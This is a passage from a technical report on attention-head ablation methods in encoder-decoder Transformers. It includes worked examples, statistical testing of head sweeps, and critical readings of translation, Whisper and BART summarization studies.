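In the example, scores of $\log 6$, $\log 2$, 0 and 0 produce the original weights. If the set is the first token alone, $S = 2 + 1 + 1 = 4$. Raising the first token's score from about 1.79 to $\log 396 \approx 5.98$ gives it a share of 0.99, and lowering the score to about −3.21 gives it a share of 0.01. The other three tokens keep their proportions, so the weighted average of their values is still 1.0, as it was when the mask hid the first token. The output is $5C + 1.0\,(1 - C)$, which is 4.96 at $C = 0.99$, 1.04 at $C = 0.01$, and the original 3.4 at $C = 0.6$.

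This is the only one of the four methods that can raise a head's attention to one token by a chosen amount. It can therefore reveal a head that doesn't attend to the right noun but would help if it did. Mąka and colleagues used attention shares of 0.01, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.99 for some models and only 0.01 and 0.99 for others.

When the set contains more than one token, the formula gives them all equal weight. The first two tokens of the example already have a combined share of 0.8, but using the formula to set that same share gives each token 0.4 and lowers the output from 3.4 to 2.6. As $C$ approaches 1, the output approaches 3.0, whereas masking the other two tokens gives 4.0. This equal weighting matters for nouns that the tokenizer splits into several pieces. Adding the same amount to the score of every token in the set would change their combined share while keeping their relative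 weights.

### Changes to attention can add information

Uniform attention changes the output of some heads more than zeroing does. Suppose a head puts 0.97 of its attention on the third token, whose value is 0, and 0.01 on each of the others, and its output is 0.08. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found this behavior in translation, where heads put unused attention on the end-of-sentence marker. Zeroing such a head changes almost nothing. Uniform attention raises its output to 2.0, 25 times the original, and masking the third token raises it to 2.67. The decoder then receives source content at a step where the head normally supplies very little, and any loss of quality would come from this added content.

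It therefore helps to run both changes on the same head. If only flattening does harm, the head was probably idle and the flattened version is interfering. If only zeroing does harm, the decoder relies on something in the head's output, but not on its choice of tokens. One would expect both to do harm if the head selects tokens, though general damage could produce the same result.

In the example, uniform attention gives 2.0 and a forced share of 0.01 gives 1.04, but Mąka and colleagues found that the two methods had matching results in their translation models, probably because real sources are longer. In a source of 50 tokens, uniform attention gives each token 0.02, which is close to 0.01. The forced share is still the more precise test because it can lower attention to the noun while keeping the other weights in proportion, whereas uniform attention changes the head's attention to both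 the source pronoun and the noun.

Changing one head also changes where later heads attend. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a way to prevent this, which it calls pattern-preserving ablation. The first run records the attention weights of every head in the intact model, and the second run removes the chosen head while reusing the recorded weights everywhere else. The paper reports similar results with and without this precaution.

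Freezing the attention weights would have a more clear-cut effect in an encoder-decoder, because later cross-attention heads take their keys and values from the encoder, which changes in the decoder don't affect. Only their queries can change, so with frozen attention weights their outputs would not change at all. Comparing ablations with and without frozen attention weights would show how much of an effect depends on later heads attending to different source tokens.

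### What to put in place of the output

Output ablation replaces the head's output with some other value, and zero is only one option. Oskin (2026) points out in *Through the Looking Glass* that a Transformer has no built-in value that means "no information". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise calls zero an arbitrary value for the model. Many models add a learned bias to each value vector. Since the attention weights add up to one, the head passes on that bias in full at every step, wherever it attends. Zeroing the output removes this bias, even though the bias carries no information about the source.

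*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a head's output into its average over many inputs and the deviation from that average on a given input. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, which removes only the deviation. Resampling replaces the output with the head's output on another input, and optimal ablation replaces it with a constant fitted to minimize the model's loss.

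Suppose the head outputs 3.4 for the example sentence and 1.0 for a second sentence. Suppose also that replacing the output with $a$ adds $3(a - 3.4)^2$ to the loss on the first sentence and $(a - 1)^2$ on the second, so errors on the first matter more.

| Replacement | Value inserted | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 17.84 |
| Resampled | 3.4 or 1.0, at random | 5.76 |
| Mean | 2.2 | 2.88 |
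| Optimal constant | 2.8 | 2.16 |

None of these values contains information about which of the two sentences the decoder is translating, yet the loss varies by a factor of eight. The optimal constant is closer to 3.4 than to 1.0 because the first sentence is more sensitive. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives an approximate formula for the optimal constant. In this simple case, the formula gives the mean of the head's outputs weighted by sensitivity, $(3 \cdot 3.4 + 1 \cdot 1.0)/4 = 2.8$. If every input were equally sensitive, the optimal constant would be the ordinary mean.

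Real networks have no exact formula for the best constant, so Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. They replace the head's output before it passes through $W^O$, so that the fitted constant is always something the head could have written to the residual stream. If the constant is the same at every position, one can then multiply it by the head's part of $W^O$, add the result to the layer's bias and remove the head.

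### Deleting information and supplying false information

Li and Janson begin their case for the optimal constant by distinguishing two ways a replacement can hurt performance. It can delete information that later layers need, or it can give those layers misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Spoofing happens when the replacement makes one input look like another or creates a combination of signals that did not occur in training.

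They illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs and depends on a single component to tell them apart. The pronoun example from the previous section works the same way if one head is the decoder's only source for the gender of "bat", the only alternative is a masculine noun, and both are equally common. Without the head's information, the best the decoder can do is give "sie" and "er" a probability of 0.5 each, at a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the head instead supplies the value it had for the masculine noun, the decoder writes "er" with certainty and the loss is infinite. Only the first loss measures how much the missing information helped the decoder.

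The proof that the optimal constant gives the smallest loss is short. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss over inputs when the constant $a$ replaces the head's output, and let $a^*$ be the constant that minimizes it. Any method that removes all the head's information about the input must choose its replacement $A$ without regard to that input. Its loss is then an average of $g$ over the values it might choose, and an average can't be lower than the minimum:

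$$\mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \ge \min_a g(a) = g(a^*)$$

This result applies to zero, mean and resampled replacements. The optimal constant removes as much information as these three do, so Li and Janson attribute any additional loss from the replacements to spoofing.

The argument is sound, but it applies only to the inputs used for fitting and to the true minimum, which gradient descent approximates. Li and Janson also acknowledge that the optimal constant may still mislead the model somewhat if every possible value resembles some real input, and that it may activate routes through the model that the task doesn't normally use. The result doesn't cover uniform attention, masking or forced shares, because their outputs still depend on the source. For example, giving the idle head uniform attention could harm performance more than replacing its output with the best constant, even though uniform attention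 keeps more source information.

Replacing a head's output with the optimal constant gives a fair estimate of how much the decoder needs information from that head, with less of the damage that an unusual replacement causes. But the 1.4 that comes from favouring certain tokens and the 2.0 that comes from averaging them all both vary with the source, so this method can't separate them and isn't enough on its own to identify source-token selection.

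### How much the replacement value matters

Li and Janson compared ways of replacing a component's output in GPT-2 small, a decoder-only model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". They ablated each attention head and feed-forward block in turn and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. The average shift was 0.0584 with zeros, 0.0559 with resampling, 0.0405 with means and 0.0035 with optimal constants. If the optimal figure is close to the true effect of losing the information, most of the shift under the other methods came from the replacement itself.

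The comparison also included counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a nearly identical sentence with different names. Because only the names differ, this removes little other information and is unlikely to disrupt later layers. Optimal ablation ranked components most similarly to counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. Zero ablation is therefore a poor way to rank components here, and it also overstates their importance.

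For the pronoun test, a counterfactual source could replace "bat" with a noun whose German translation has a different gender. This is about as close as output ablation comes to testing selection, since the two runs differ in only one source word. However, papers use "resample" for both methods. In Li and Janson it means an output from an independently drawn input, while *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses it for an output from a counterfactual example.

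Oskin's September 2026 measurement shows how much the choice can matter. It used a circuit, a small set of components that seems to account for a prediction, in a decoder-only model with the GPT-2 small architecture. The circuit's components were single feed-forward units and single channels of attention heads.

| Replacement | Prediction changed when the circuit was removed | Prediction preserved when only the circuit was kept |
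|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resampled | 75% | 3% |

When everything outside the circuit was replaced, the model kept 33% of its predictions with zeros but only 3% with resampled values. According to Oskin, most of what the model writes at a position pushes the output away from the predicted token, and zeros remove that opposition. The 33% therefore overstates how well the circuit works alone. Removing the circuit instead gave similar results with all three replacements.

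The contrast between the two tests probably holds for cross-attention too, though we can't assume the percentages do. Replacing one head out of 96 leaves most of the model's normal signals in place. Keeping only one head per layer and replacing the rest is closer to the right-hand column, so the result may depend heavily on what replaces them.

Other decoder-only results fit this pattern. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads that Llama-3.1-8B relied on for school mathematics problems. The score fell by 40.6 with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a difference well within the variation between runs. Smaller effects are less robust. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits worked slightly better on the band of inputs they came from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model with resample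 ablation, but in none with mean ablation, and it vanished with zero ablation. The paper attributed the advantage to the resampled values rather than to real specialization.

Mean ablation is also an unreliable default. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, its practical versions often barely distinguished between groups of heads. The study therefore used zeros, so a large drop in performance is evidence only that the model needs the heads when tested by complete removal. For cross-attention, a reasonable approach is to test every head with zeros or means, which take little compute, and then use an optimal constant or a counterfactual source to retest the heads that stand out.

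Speech offers an example with cross-attention. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, changed individual heads in Whisper large-v3, using both zeros and outputs recorded while the model processed white noise. They blended the recorded output $a^{\text{ref}}$ with the original one:

$$\tilde a = (1 - \beta)\,a^{\text{orig}} + \beta\,a^{\text{ref}}$$

With an original output of 3.4 and a recorded one of 1.0, $\beta = 0.5$ gives 2.2 and $\beta = 1$ gives the recorded value. The paper's definition also allows values above 1, which move the output past the recorded value, so $\beta = 1.5$ gives −0.2. White noise is not a neutral input, even though it contains no words. In the same paper, a simple classifier separated speech from non-speech perfectly using the decoder's internal state in layers 10 to 28. An output recorded on noise may therefore carry the information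 that nobody is speaking, which is false for a recording of speech.

### Details that change the result

Averages and resampled values need to come from the same decoder position as the output they replace. Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each token position from 20,000 samples. They pooled the late positions because few prompts were long enough to reach them, and a mean taken from one prompt would equal that prompt's own value. They left the first position untouched because it always holds the same start token, so its value never varies. In cross-attention, the first position's output needs replacing too, because the decoder reads the source there to predict the first output word, so the output varies with the source.

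A cross-attention head produces one vector per output step however long the source is, so source length doesn't complicate replacing the head's output. A random replacement should stay the same across the conditions being compared, so *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws one value per head and reuses it.

Padding affects ablations that change attention weights. Models process several sources at once and extend the shorter ones with dummy tokens to a common length. If the four-token source is padded to eight tokens and uniform attention includes the padding, each token gets a weight of 1/8. The output is then 1.0 instead of 2.0, assuming the padding has values of zero. The model's padding mask must therefore stay in place, and $n$ must count only real tokens. Whisper is a special case because it extends every short recording to 30 seconds with silence and lets the decoder attend to all of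 it. Flattening a head on a five-second clip therefore spreads most of its attention over silence unless the experimenter masks the silence.

If a summary shares no words with its article, there are no salient tokens and every entry of $\tilde m$ is $-\infty$. The softmax then divides zero by zero and returns an invalid number. Some software uses a very large negative number in place of $-\infty$, which can be worse because no error appears. Adding such a large number erases the differences between scores, so the head switches to uniform attention. It is safer to leave the head unchanged for these inputs and report how many there were. Keeping the end-of-sentence marker visible also prevents the problem and gives an idle head a token to attend to, but it makes the mask less strict.

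Beam search keeps several partial outputs, or candidates, and extends the most promising ones. The same source mask applies to every candidate, so it must be copied for each. A replacement recorded for a particular prefix must stay with its candidate when the search reorders the candidates. Cao and Wang used a beam size of 1 in their head-by-head analysis to save computing time, and 5 or 6 for their final summaries. With a larger beam, the search may drop a candidate that the ablation has damaged, so the intact and altered models should use the same beam size.

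To save computing time, most decoders calculate the cross-attention keys and values once per source and reuse them at every step, so editing the encoder's output after that point has no effect. Changes to the scores, weights or head output still take effect because the decoder recalculates those at each step. Decoder self-attention also stores keys and values for the output written so far. If an experimenter ablates a head at step 5 and restores it at step 6, the layers above that head still hold altered keys and values for step 5, which can change later predictions. To study step 6 on its own, the experimenter has to rebuild the stored keys and values with the intact model.

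The same issue arises when a change applies at every step. Suppose an experimenter ablates a head throughout a sentence under teacher forcing and scores only the word "accessible". The ablation changes the decoder's internal states even though the prefix is fixed, and self-attention carries those changes forward. A lower probability for "accessible" may then result from ablating the head several words earlier. Mąka and colleagues apply uniform attention only at the positions that predict the pronoun and leave the head unchanged elsewhere. This is better for testing whether a head selects the source token for a particular word.

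Cao and Wang instead keep one mask for the whole summary, which suits their aim of steering the complete text. The mask can stop a head from attending to irrelevant parts of the article, but it leaves the same salient tokens visible at every step, so the head's own scores still determine which of them it selects at each step.

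## Removing heads one at a time and reading the results

A sweep applies the chosen change to each head in turn and compares each result with the intact model's score. The loop takes a few lines of code, but deciding which differences are real is harder, and interpreting those is harder still.

### Running the sweep

Before removing any head, the experimenter fixes the test sentences, decoding settings and scoring script, then records the intact model's score. The scoring script alone can noticeably change the score. In *AURA*, Shankar, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Whisper large-v3 on street noises such as sirens and drilling, for which the correct transcript is empty. The model produced text for 98.00% of the clips if a lone punctuation mark counted as text, but for 89.18% if a standard text normalizer ran first. An experimenter who changed the script partway through a sweep could mistake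 a difference of almost nine points for the effect of removing a head.

The experimenter then ablates one head, reruns the whole test set, saves the output for each sentence, restores the head and moves on to the next. The saved outputs make it possible to run a paired test such as paired bootstrap resampling. In this test, a program draws sentences at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original set. It scores the intact and ablated models on that sample, then repeats the process many times. If ablation lowered the score, the p-value is roughly the share of samples on which the ablated model did at least as well as the intact one.

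Pairing helps because sentences differ in difficulty far more than the two models differ from each other. Suppose the intact model scores 20, 40, 60 and 80 on four sentences and the ablated model scores 19, 39, 59 and 79. The two groups of scores overlap almost completely, but if we keep each sentence's two scores together, the ablated model averages one point lower in every possible draw.

Michel and colleagues used this test with 1,000 draws for translation. Each draw requires recomputing BLEU, because BLEU pools its counts over the whole test set instead of averaging sentence scores. For word error rate, Shankar and colleagues used a matched-pairs test that compares the two systems' errors segment by segment.

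### Reading 96 differences

Michel and colleagues carried out the founding study of this kind. Their English-French model has six layers, with 16 heads per layer for each type of attention, and it scored 36.05 BLEU on newstest2013, a set of news articles. They removed each of the 96 encoder self-attention heads one at a time. Only eight removals changed BLEU significantly at the 1% level, and four of those raised it. The largest loss was 0.53 BLEU, and the largest gain was 0.24.

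Three removals each raised BLEU by the same amount, 0.15, but only one of these increases was statistically significant, presumably because that removal affected sentences more consistently.

If none of the 96 heads mattered, a test at the 1% level would still flag 96 × 0.01 = 0.96 of them on average. About one of the eight could be a false positive, and the results don't show which. False positives may also occur in clusters, because every comparison uses the same intact translations. Of the 96 removals, 71 raised BLEU at least slightly, possibly because the intact model happened to score a little low on this test set, which would push all 96 differences upwards. This may have inflated some of the four significant gains, so they are weak evidence that the heads were harmful.

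The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. To limit the chance of any false positive among 96 heads to 5%, each p-value has to be below 0.05/96 ≈ 0.0005. With 1,000 draws, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.001, so the bootstrap needs many more draws, perhaps 20,000. The extra draws add little computation because the model doesn't have to translate anything again.

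The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the heads it flags. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the tolerated share, and then flags the first $k$ heads. To flag eight heads out of 96 with $q = 0.05$, the eighth-smallest p-value must be at most 0.0042. This method suits a sweep whose purpose is to find candidates for further tests, while Bonferroni suits a claim about one particular head.

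No correction helps if the test set is unusual, so the sweep should be repeated on a second dataset. Michel and colleagues repeated theirs on MTNT, a collection of Reddit comments. The effects of removing each head correlated above 0.5 between the two datasets, and the heads with the largest effects tended to be the same. They took this as evidence that the most important heads are "universally" important. That seems too strong to me, because a correlation of 0.5 means that one set of effects accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

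### The gradient score as a shortcut

A sweep needs one run per head, but a gradient can estimate every head's effect at once. The switch $\xi_h$ is either 0 or 1 in the sweep, yet the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ varies smoothly with it, so the slope at $\xi_h = 1$ gives a forecast of what happens at 0. Michel and colleagues take the size of this slope for each example and average it over the data:

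$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,a_h^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial a_h}\right|$$

Here $a_h$ is what the head adds to the residual stream. The second form follows from the chain rule, because the switch multiplies $a_h$. One forward and one backward pass per example give the score for every head. In a later account of the work, Michel and colleagues compare this with removing the translation model's 288 heads one at a time, which takes 289 forward passes.

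The score predicts the effect of setting $a_h$ to zero. If $a_h$ is replaced with another value $r$, the predicted change in loss is $(r - a_h)^\top\, \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial a_h$, which takes no more compute.

The forecast uses the slope at one end only, so it fails when the curve is flat there. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example of a function that rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1 but has a slope of just 0.034 at 1. If a head's switch behaved like this, the forecast would underestimate the head's importance by a factor of about 29.

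Attention can produce such flat stretches. Suppose a later head puts 0.99 of its attention on one token, and removing an earlier head would lower that token's score by 5. The slope of a softmax weight with respect to its own score is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, here 0.0099, so the first-order estimate of the new weight is 0.99 − 5 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.94. The true value is 0.40. *AtP* (2024), which studies such gradient estimates in language models, found that many of the important components they missed were queries and keys whose attention was probably saturated in this way. As of November 2026, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still lists whether the first-order estimate is adequate as an open problem.

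Averaging the slope over many settings of the switch between 0 and 1 recovers the true difference. For a single head, this takes several passes, whereas ablating the head takes one.

*AtP* can also miss heads because of cancellation. A component can push the output one way directly and the opposite way through later layers, and the gradient estimates of these two effects may nearly cancel even if the true effects do not. The proposed fix blocks the gradient at a later layer so that the two estimates no longer offset each other.

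Michel and colleagues found the absolute value in $I_h$ crucial because positive and negative slopes from different examples would otherwise cancel. But it also gives a score of about 0.2 to a head that lowers the loss by 0.2 on half the examples and raises it by 0.2 on the other half, even though removing that head leaves the average loss unchanged. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) therefore also keeps the signed slope, which is negative for heads that help and positive for heads that may do harm.

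Michel and colleagues also rescale the scores so that every layer's vector of scores has the same norm. The rescaled scores are useful only for comparing heads within a layer, because rescaling removes differences in how much the model depends on each layer. Comparing layers requires the original scores. Removing heads also makes the scores out of date, as *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) points out, because the gradients of the remaining heads change.

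Even so, the gradient score worked better than the sweep for deciding which heads to prune. In one of the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, the reviewer asks how ranking heads by their effect on BLEU could do worse when BLEU was the target. Noise is a likely reason, because if 88 of the 96 differences are not significant, the order of those 88 is close to arbitrary. The gradient score uses the loss, which reflects small changes in probability even when the translation stays the same.

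The shortcut is unnecessary for a model with 96 cross-attention heads. It is more useful for a model such as Whisper large-v3, which has 640, as long as the experimenter then ablates the high-scoring heads and a sample of the low-scoring ones.

### What the translation study found in cross-attention

The eight significant heads were all in encoder self-attention. Michel and colleagues give no such table of single-head removals for cross-attention. Their cross-attention results come from removing many heads at once.

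One experiment in "Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" kept only the best head in a layer and removed the other 15, leaving every other layer intact. The best head was initially chosen on the same sentences used to report its score, and a NeurIPS reviewer objected. In response, the appendix reports results with the head chosen on newstest2013 and tested on newstest2014.

| Cross-attention layer | BLEU change, chosen and tested on newstest2013 | BLEU change, tested on newstest2014 |
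|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.24 | +0.02 |
| 2 | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| 3 | +0.05 | −0.42 |
| 4 | −0.24 | −0.60 |
| 5 | −1.55 | −2.75 |
| 6 | −13.56 | −18.89 |

The same pattern appears on new sentences, and most of the losses are larger. Part of the increase probably comes from no longer choosing the best head on the test data, and part may come from the test set itself. The losses in decoder self-attention are small by comparison, at most 0.04 BLEU for any layer on newstest2013 and 0.66 on newstest2014.

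Another experiment pruned heads of one attention type throughout the model, starting with those that had the lowest gradient scores. Translation quality collapsed once more than 60% of the cross-attention heads were gone. When encoder or decoder self-attention heads were pruned instead, the model still scored around 30 BLEU with only 20% of the heads of that type left.

The 60% figure depends on the order of removal. Because of the rescaling, the last layer's scores were no higher overall than the first layer's, so the order did not favor keeping heads in the last layer, where they mattered most. The first four layers could each run on one head with a loss of at most 0.6 BLEU. Removing 15 heads from each of them would remove 60 of 96, or 62.5%, and leave the last two layers intact. Nobody has reported this test on the model, and the losses might compound, but a different order could well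 change the point at which performance collapses.

These results show that the decoder depends on cross-attention, especially in the last layer, where no later cross-attention can compensate for the removed heads. They do not show that the removed heads selected source tokens, because zeroing 15 heads also removes the plain source average that each supplies. It also leaves the later computation with one term instead of the sixteen it was trained on.

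BLEU can't separate these possibilities. Suppose the reference is "The company laid off 300 employees." One ablated model outputs "200" instead of "300", losing a fact from the source, and another misspells "laid" as "layed". Counting the full stop as a token, both outputs match 6 of 7 single words, 4 of 6 pairs, 2 of 5 triples and 1 of 4 sequences of four, so both score 48.9.

The decoder layer that the model depends on most may also not be the one that aligns best. In the German-English model that Chen and colleagues studied, the fifth of six decoder layers aligned best with the upcoming word. In the English-French model, removing most of the fifth layer's heads lowered BLEU by 1.55, compared with 13.56 for the sixth. This is only suggestive because the models differ, but ranking layers by BLEU loss could put the wrong layer first when the aim is to find word aligners.

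### A repetition head in Whisper

Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating the same words. Glazer and colleagues looked for the cause in Whisper large-v3, whose decoder has 32 layers with 20 cross-attention heads each. They either zeroed the cross-attention, self-attention and feed-forward outputs of every decoder layer or replaced them with outputs recorded on clean speech that did not cause repetition.

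Only cross-attention made a difference. Replacing its output in layer 23 resolved 76% of the cases, and doing so in layer 18 resolved a further 13%. Within layer 18, head 13 alone suppressed repetition by 78.1%. This result is closer to this report's subject than the translation study because it concerns a single cross-attention head and a specific failure. The null results for self-attention and feed-forward layers suggest that not just any disturbance breaks a loop.

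The choice of recordings is less satisfactory. The test set is 102 Japanese and English utterances from CommonVoice, a public collection of recorded sentences. The paper describes these utterances as prone to repetition but gives no rule for selecting them. If they were just the ones on which the intact model looped, its failure rate started at 100% and no intervention could have raised it. A fair test would add similar utterances on which the model did not loop, to see whether the same intervention ever starts a loop.

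The 78.1% is hard to interpret. It can't be a share of the 102 utterances, since 79 of them would be 77.5% and 80 would be 78.4%. It may refer to a subset, or to the amount of repeated text. The paper also doesn't specify whether the figure comes from zeroing or replacement, or what counted as a resolved case. If an empty transcript counted, a decoder that produced no text would resolve every case.

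The paper also doesn't report the other heads' scores, so a reader can't tell whether head 13 scored much higher than the rest or only slightly higher. Picking the best of many heads and reporting its score on the same utterances inflates that score. The NeurIPS reviewer raised this objection to the translation study.

Glazer and colleagues write that these components could be steered or fine-tuned without degrading core performance, but they report no word error rate for the intervention on ordinary speech. Speech that really is repetitive needs a separate test. One of their triggers is a speaker who says "hey" ten times, which Whisper transcribes as hundreds, but a correct transcript still contains all ten. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) ran this kind of test on fine-tuned models and found that none of 66 training runs deleted more than 0.6% of the repeated speech. The paper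 also shows why one ordinary benchmark isn't enough, since every fine-tuned model it tested on FLEURS, a multilingual speech benchmark, did worse than the original.

It is still unclear what head 13 does. During one repetitive output, the cross-attention output of layer 18 started large and then shrank, while the self-attention output stayed high. Glazer and colleagues suggest that the decoder first loses its place in the audio and self-attention then keeps the loop going. But zeroing a head doesn't restore a lost connection to the audio. If zeroing is what worked, head 13 may instead have been repeatedly directing the decoder to the same stretch of audio, which would mean it was selecting the wrong source tokens. Plotting where the head attends during a loop, and then forcing its attention onto the next stretch of audio, would test this.

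### One index in every layer

*Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar-looking experiment, but it can't measure selection because the test clips contain no speech, and so no right source token to select. The experiment also masked heads in the decoder of Whisper large-v3, but in self-attention. It measured how often the model produced any text for UrbanSound8K, the 8,732 clips of street noise that Shankar and colleagues later used. With no heads masked, the model produced text for 99.97% of the clips, and 55.2% of the clips came out as "so".

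Wang and colleagues tested 20 "heads", numbered 0 to 19, although the decoder has 640 self-attention heads. Their description of the later fine-tuning, which trained heads 1, 6 and 11 "of each decoder layer", indicates that each number stands for 32 heads, one per layer. Those 32 heads share only their position in each layer's list. Swapping heads 1 and 2 in one layer, along with their parts of $W^O$, would change what "head 1" means without changing the model's behaviour.

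Masking index 1 lowered the hallucination rate by more than 30%, and masking 1, 6 and 11 together lowered it to 24.10%. Unlike Glazer and colleagues, Wang and colleagues also measured the effect on ordinary transcription. The word error rate rose from 2.12% to 3.57% on clean audiobook speech and from 4.07% to 5.98% on harder audiobook speech. They also describe 12 indices as robust to noise, namely those whose removal raised the hallucination rate. But the intact model already hallucinated on 99.97% of clips, so the rate could rise by only about three clips.

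The paper concludes that three heads account for over 75% of the hallucinations, but other researchers have removed most of the same hallucinations by changing other parts of the model. Shankar and colleagues trained small edits to the cross-attention heads, which cut the hallucination rate from 89.18% to 4.39% with little change in word error rate. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, altered only the encoder's internal state. This cut the hallucination rate from 95.98% to 19.88%, though word error rate on the clean audiobooks rose from 2.11% to 3.70%. The starting rates differ because each team counted hallucinations differently. If changes to self-attention, cross-attention or the encoder can each stop most of the false text, then stopping it at one of them is poor evidence that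 it begins there. Likewise, removing head 13 of layer 18 may interrupt a loop even if the loop doesn't start there.

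## Steering heads towards salient tokens in summarization

Cao and Wang used a more direct method than removing heads. They labelled the tokens a summary should draw on, hid all other tokens from one cross-attention head at a time, and measured how the summaries changed. Among experiments on single summarization heads, this one comes closest to testing how heads select source tokens, but the score used to rank the heads adds two effects that need to be separated.

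### The experiment

Cao and Wang fine-tuned BART, an encoder-decoder Transformer pre-trained on 160 GB of text. Its decoder has 12 layers with 16 cross-attention heads each, 192 in all. They used three collections of news articles with summaries: CNN/DailyMail (287,188 training articles), the New York Times (588,909) and XSum (204,045). For the head-by-head analysis, they drew 1,000 articles at random from each validation set, so they didn't use test articles to choose heads.

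A program makes the oracle labels by repeatedly finding the longest common subsequence of the article and the reference, which is the longest list of words that appear in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the article has "the company laid off 300 employees at its Leeds plant" and the reference has "in Leeds, the company cut 300 jobs". The first pass finds "the", "company" and "300", and the second finds "Leeds" among the remaining words. The labels therefore include function words such as "the".

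Each head goes through two runs. In one, a mask hides every unlabelled token from that head. In the other, the attention is uniform. If $r_{\text{ora}}$ and $r_{\text{uni}}$ are the ROUGE scores of the two runs, the head's "content selection effect" is

$$E_h = r_{\text{ora}} - r_{\text{uni}}$$

On CNN/DailyMail, Cao and Wang plot the single-head effects on a scale from about −1.6 to +1.6 points of ROUGE-1, which counts the single words a summary shares with the reference. Top layers had larger effects than bottom layers, and the last layer had the largest. The pattern was the same on the other two datasets, though the effects of individual heads varied between datasets. This may be because the datasets have different kinds of summary, or because fine-tuning changed what the heads do. Cao and Wang report no significance tests for individual heads, so the pattern across layers is more reliable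 than the rank of any one head.

### One score, two effects

The interpretation of $E_h$ depends on whether the uniform run flattens all 192 heads or only the head under test. In the first case, $r_{\text{uni}}$ is the same for every head, so subtracting it doesn't change their ranking. In the second, $r_{\text{uni}}$ differs from head to head and affects the ranking. The paper's description fits both cases, but its results fit only the second.

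Flattening every head would almost certainly ruin the summaries, much as it ruined the output of the translation model that Vashishth and colleagues tested. A run that masks one head leaves the other 191 working normally and should score far higher, so every head would have a large positive effect against that baseline. But the plotted effects are small, and Cao and Wang mark some heads as giving no improvement. The baseline must therefore be separate for each head, or at most for each layer. A baseline for each layer would preserve the ranking within a layer but could still favour one layer over another.

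Let $r_0$ be the score of the intact model. Adding and subtracting it gives

$$E_h = (r_{\text{ora}} - r_0) + (r_0 - r_{\text{uni}})$$

The first term is the gain from steering the head towards the labelled tokens, and the second is the harm from flattening the head. In this invented example, the intact model scores 40.

| Head | Oracle mask | Uniform attention | Gain from steering | Harm from flattening | Effect |
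|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40.3 | 38.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| B | 40.8 | 39.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Steering head B improves the summary more than steering head A does, even though head A's effect is more than twice as large as head B's. Almost all of head A's effect comes from the damage that flattening does.

That damage is relevant because a head that selects tokens should do worse when it can't, which would make the second term large. But flattening an idle head can also do harm, and the second term doesn't distinguish the two cases.

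The larger effects in the top layers could come from either term. In the translation model that Michel and colleagues studied, reducing cross-attention to a single head did far more harm in the last layer than in any other. If flattening a BART head also does the most harm in the last layer, that layer would show the largest effect even if the oracle mask helped equally in every layer. Cao and Wang don't report $r_0$ for the analysis articles, so the two terms can't be separated from their plots. Scoring the intact model on the same 1,000 articles would split each effect into its two terms.

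### Where the heads attend

For every word the model wrote, Cao and Wang also recorded which source word had the highest attention weight in each head. They checked whether that source word was a content word, whether it appeared in the reference summary, and whether it was the same word the model was about to write. They call the last case a copy.

Top-layer heads tended to attend to words that the model then copied. Bottom-layer heads attended more to salient words that the model was not writing at that step, and often to the first word of the article. The paper interprets this as bottom layers gathering context and top layers picking the next word. That is plausible, and the tally records attention before the model writes the word, which is the right time to study selection. But the tally only counts attention weights, so it gives no evidence of how much information the heads pass on.

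On CNN/DailyMail, the percentage scale runs to 50% for copied content words but only to 1.25% for copied words that are also in the reference. BART's summaries share a good part of their words with the reference, so a head that attends to a copied content word half the time should attend to reference words far more than 1.25% of the time. The two categories may use different totals, so only comparisons within a category seem safe.

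The scales for the first and last words of the article run to 75%. Heads that attend to the same end of the text at most steps closely resemble the idle heads in translation. Their value vectors would show whether they are idle, but the paper doesn't measure them. If these heads are idle, both runs disturb them. Uniform attention spreads their weight over the article. The oracle mask hides the first word unless it carries a label, which forces the head to attend to salient words at steps where it would normally contribute little. $E_h$ then compares two disturbed runs, neither of which resembles the head's normal behaviour. This could also explain why some heads did no better with the oracle mask than with uniform attention.

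### Masking several heads together

Cao and Wang next applied the oracle mask to more and more heads in the same layer, starting with those with the largest individual effects. Masking 15 of the 16 heads in the top layer gave the best result on CNN/DailyMail. The joint effects were large enough to need a plot scale that runs to 12 ROUGE-1 points.

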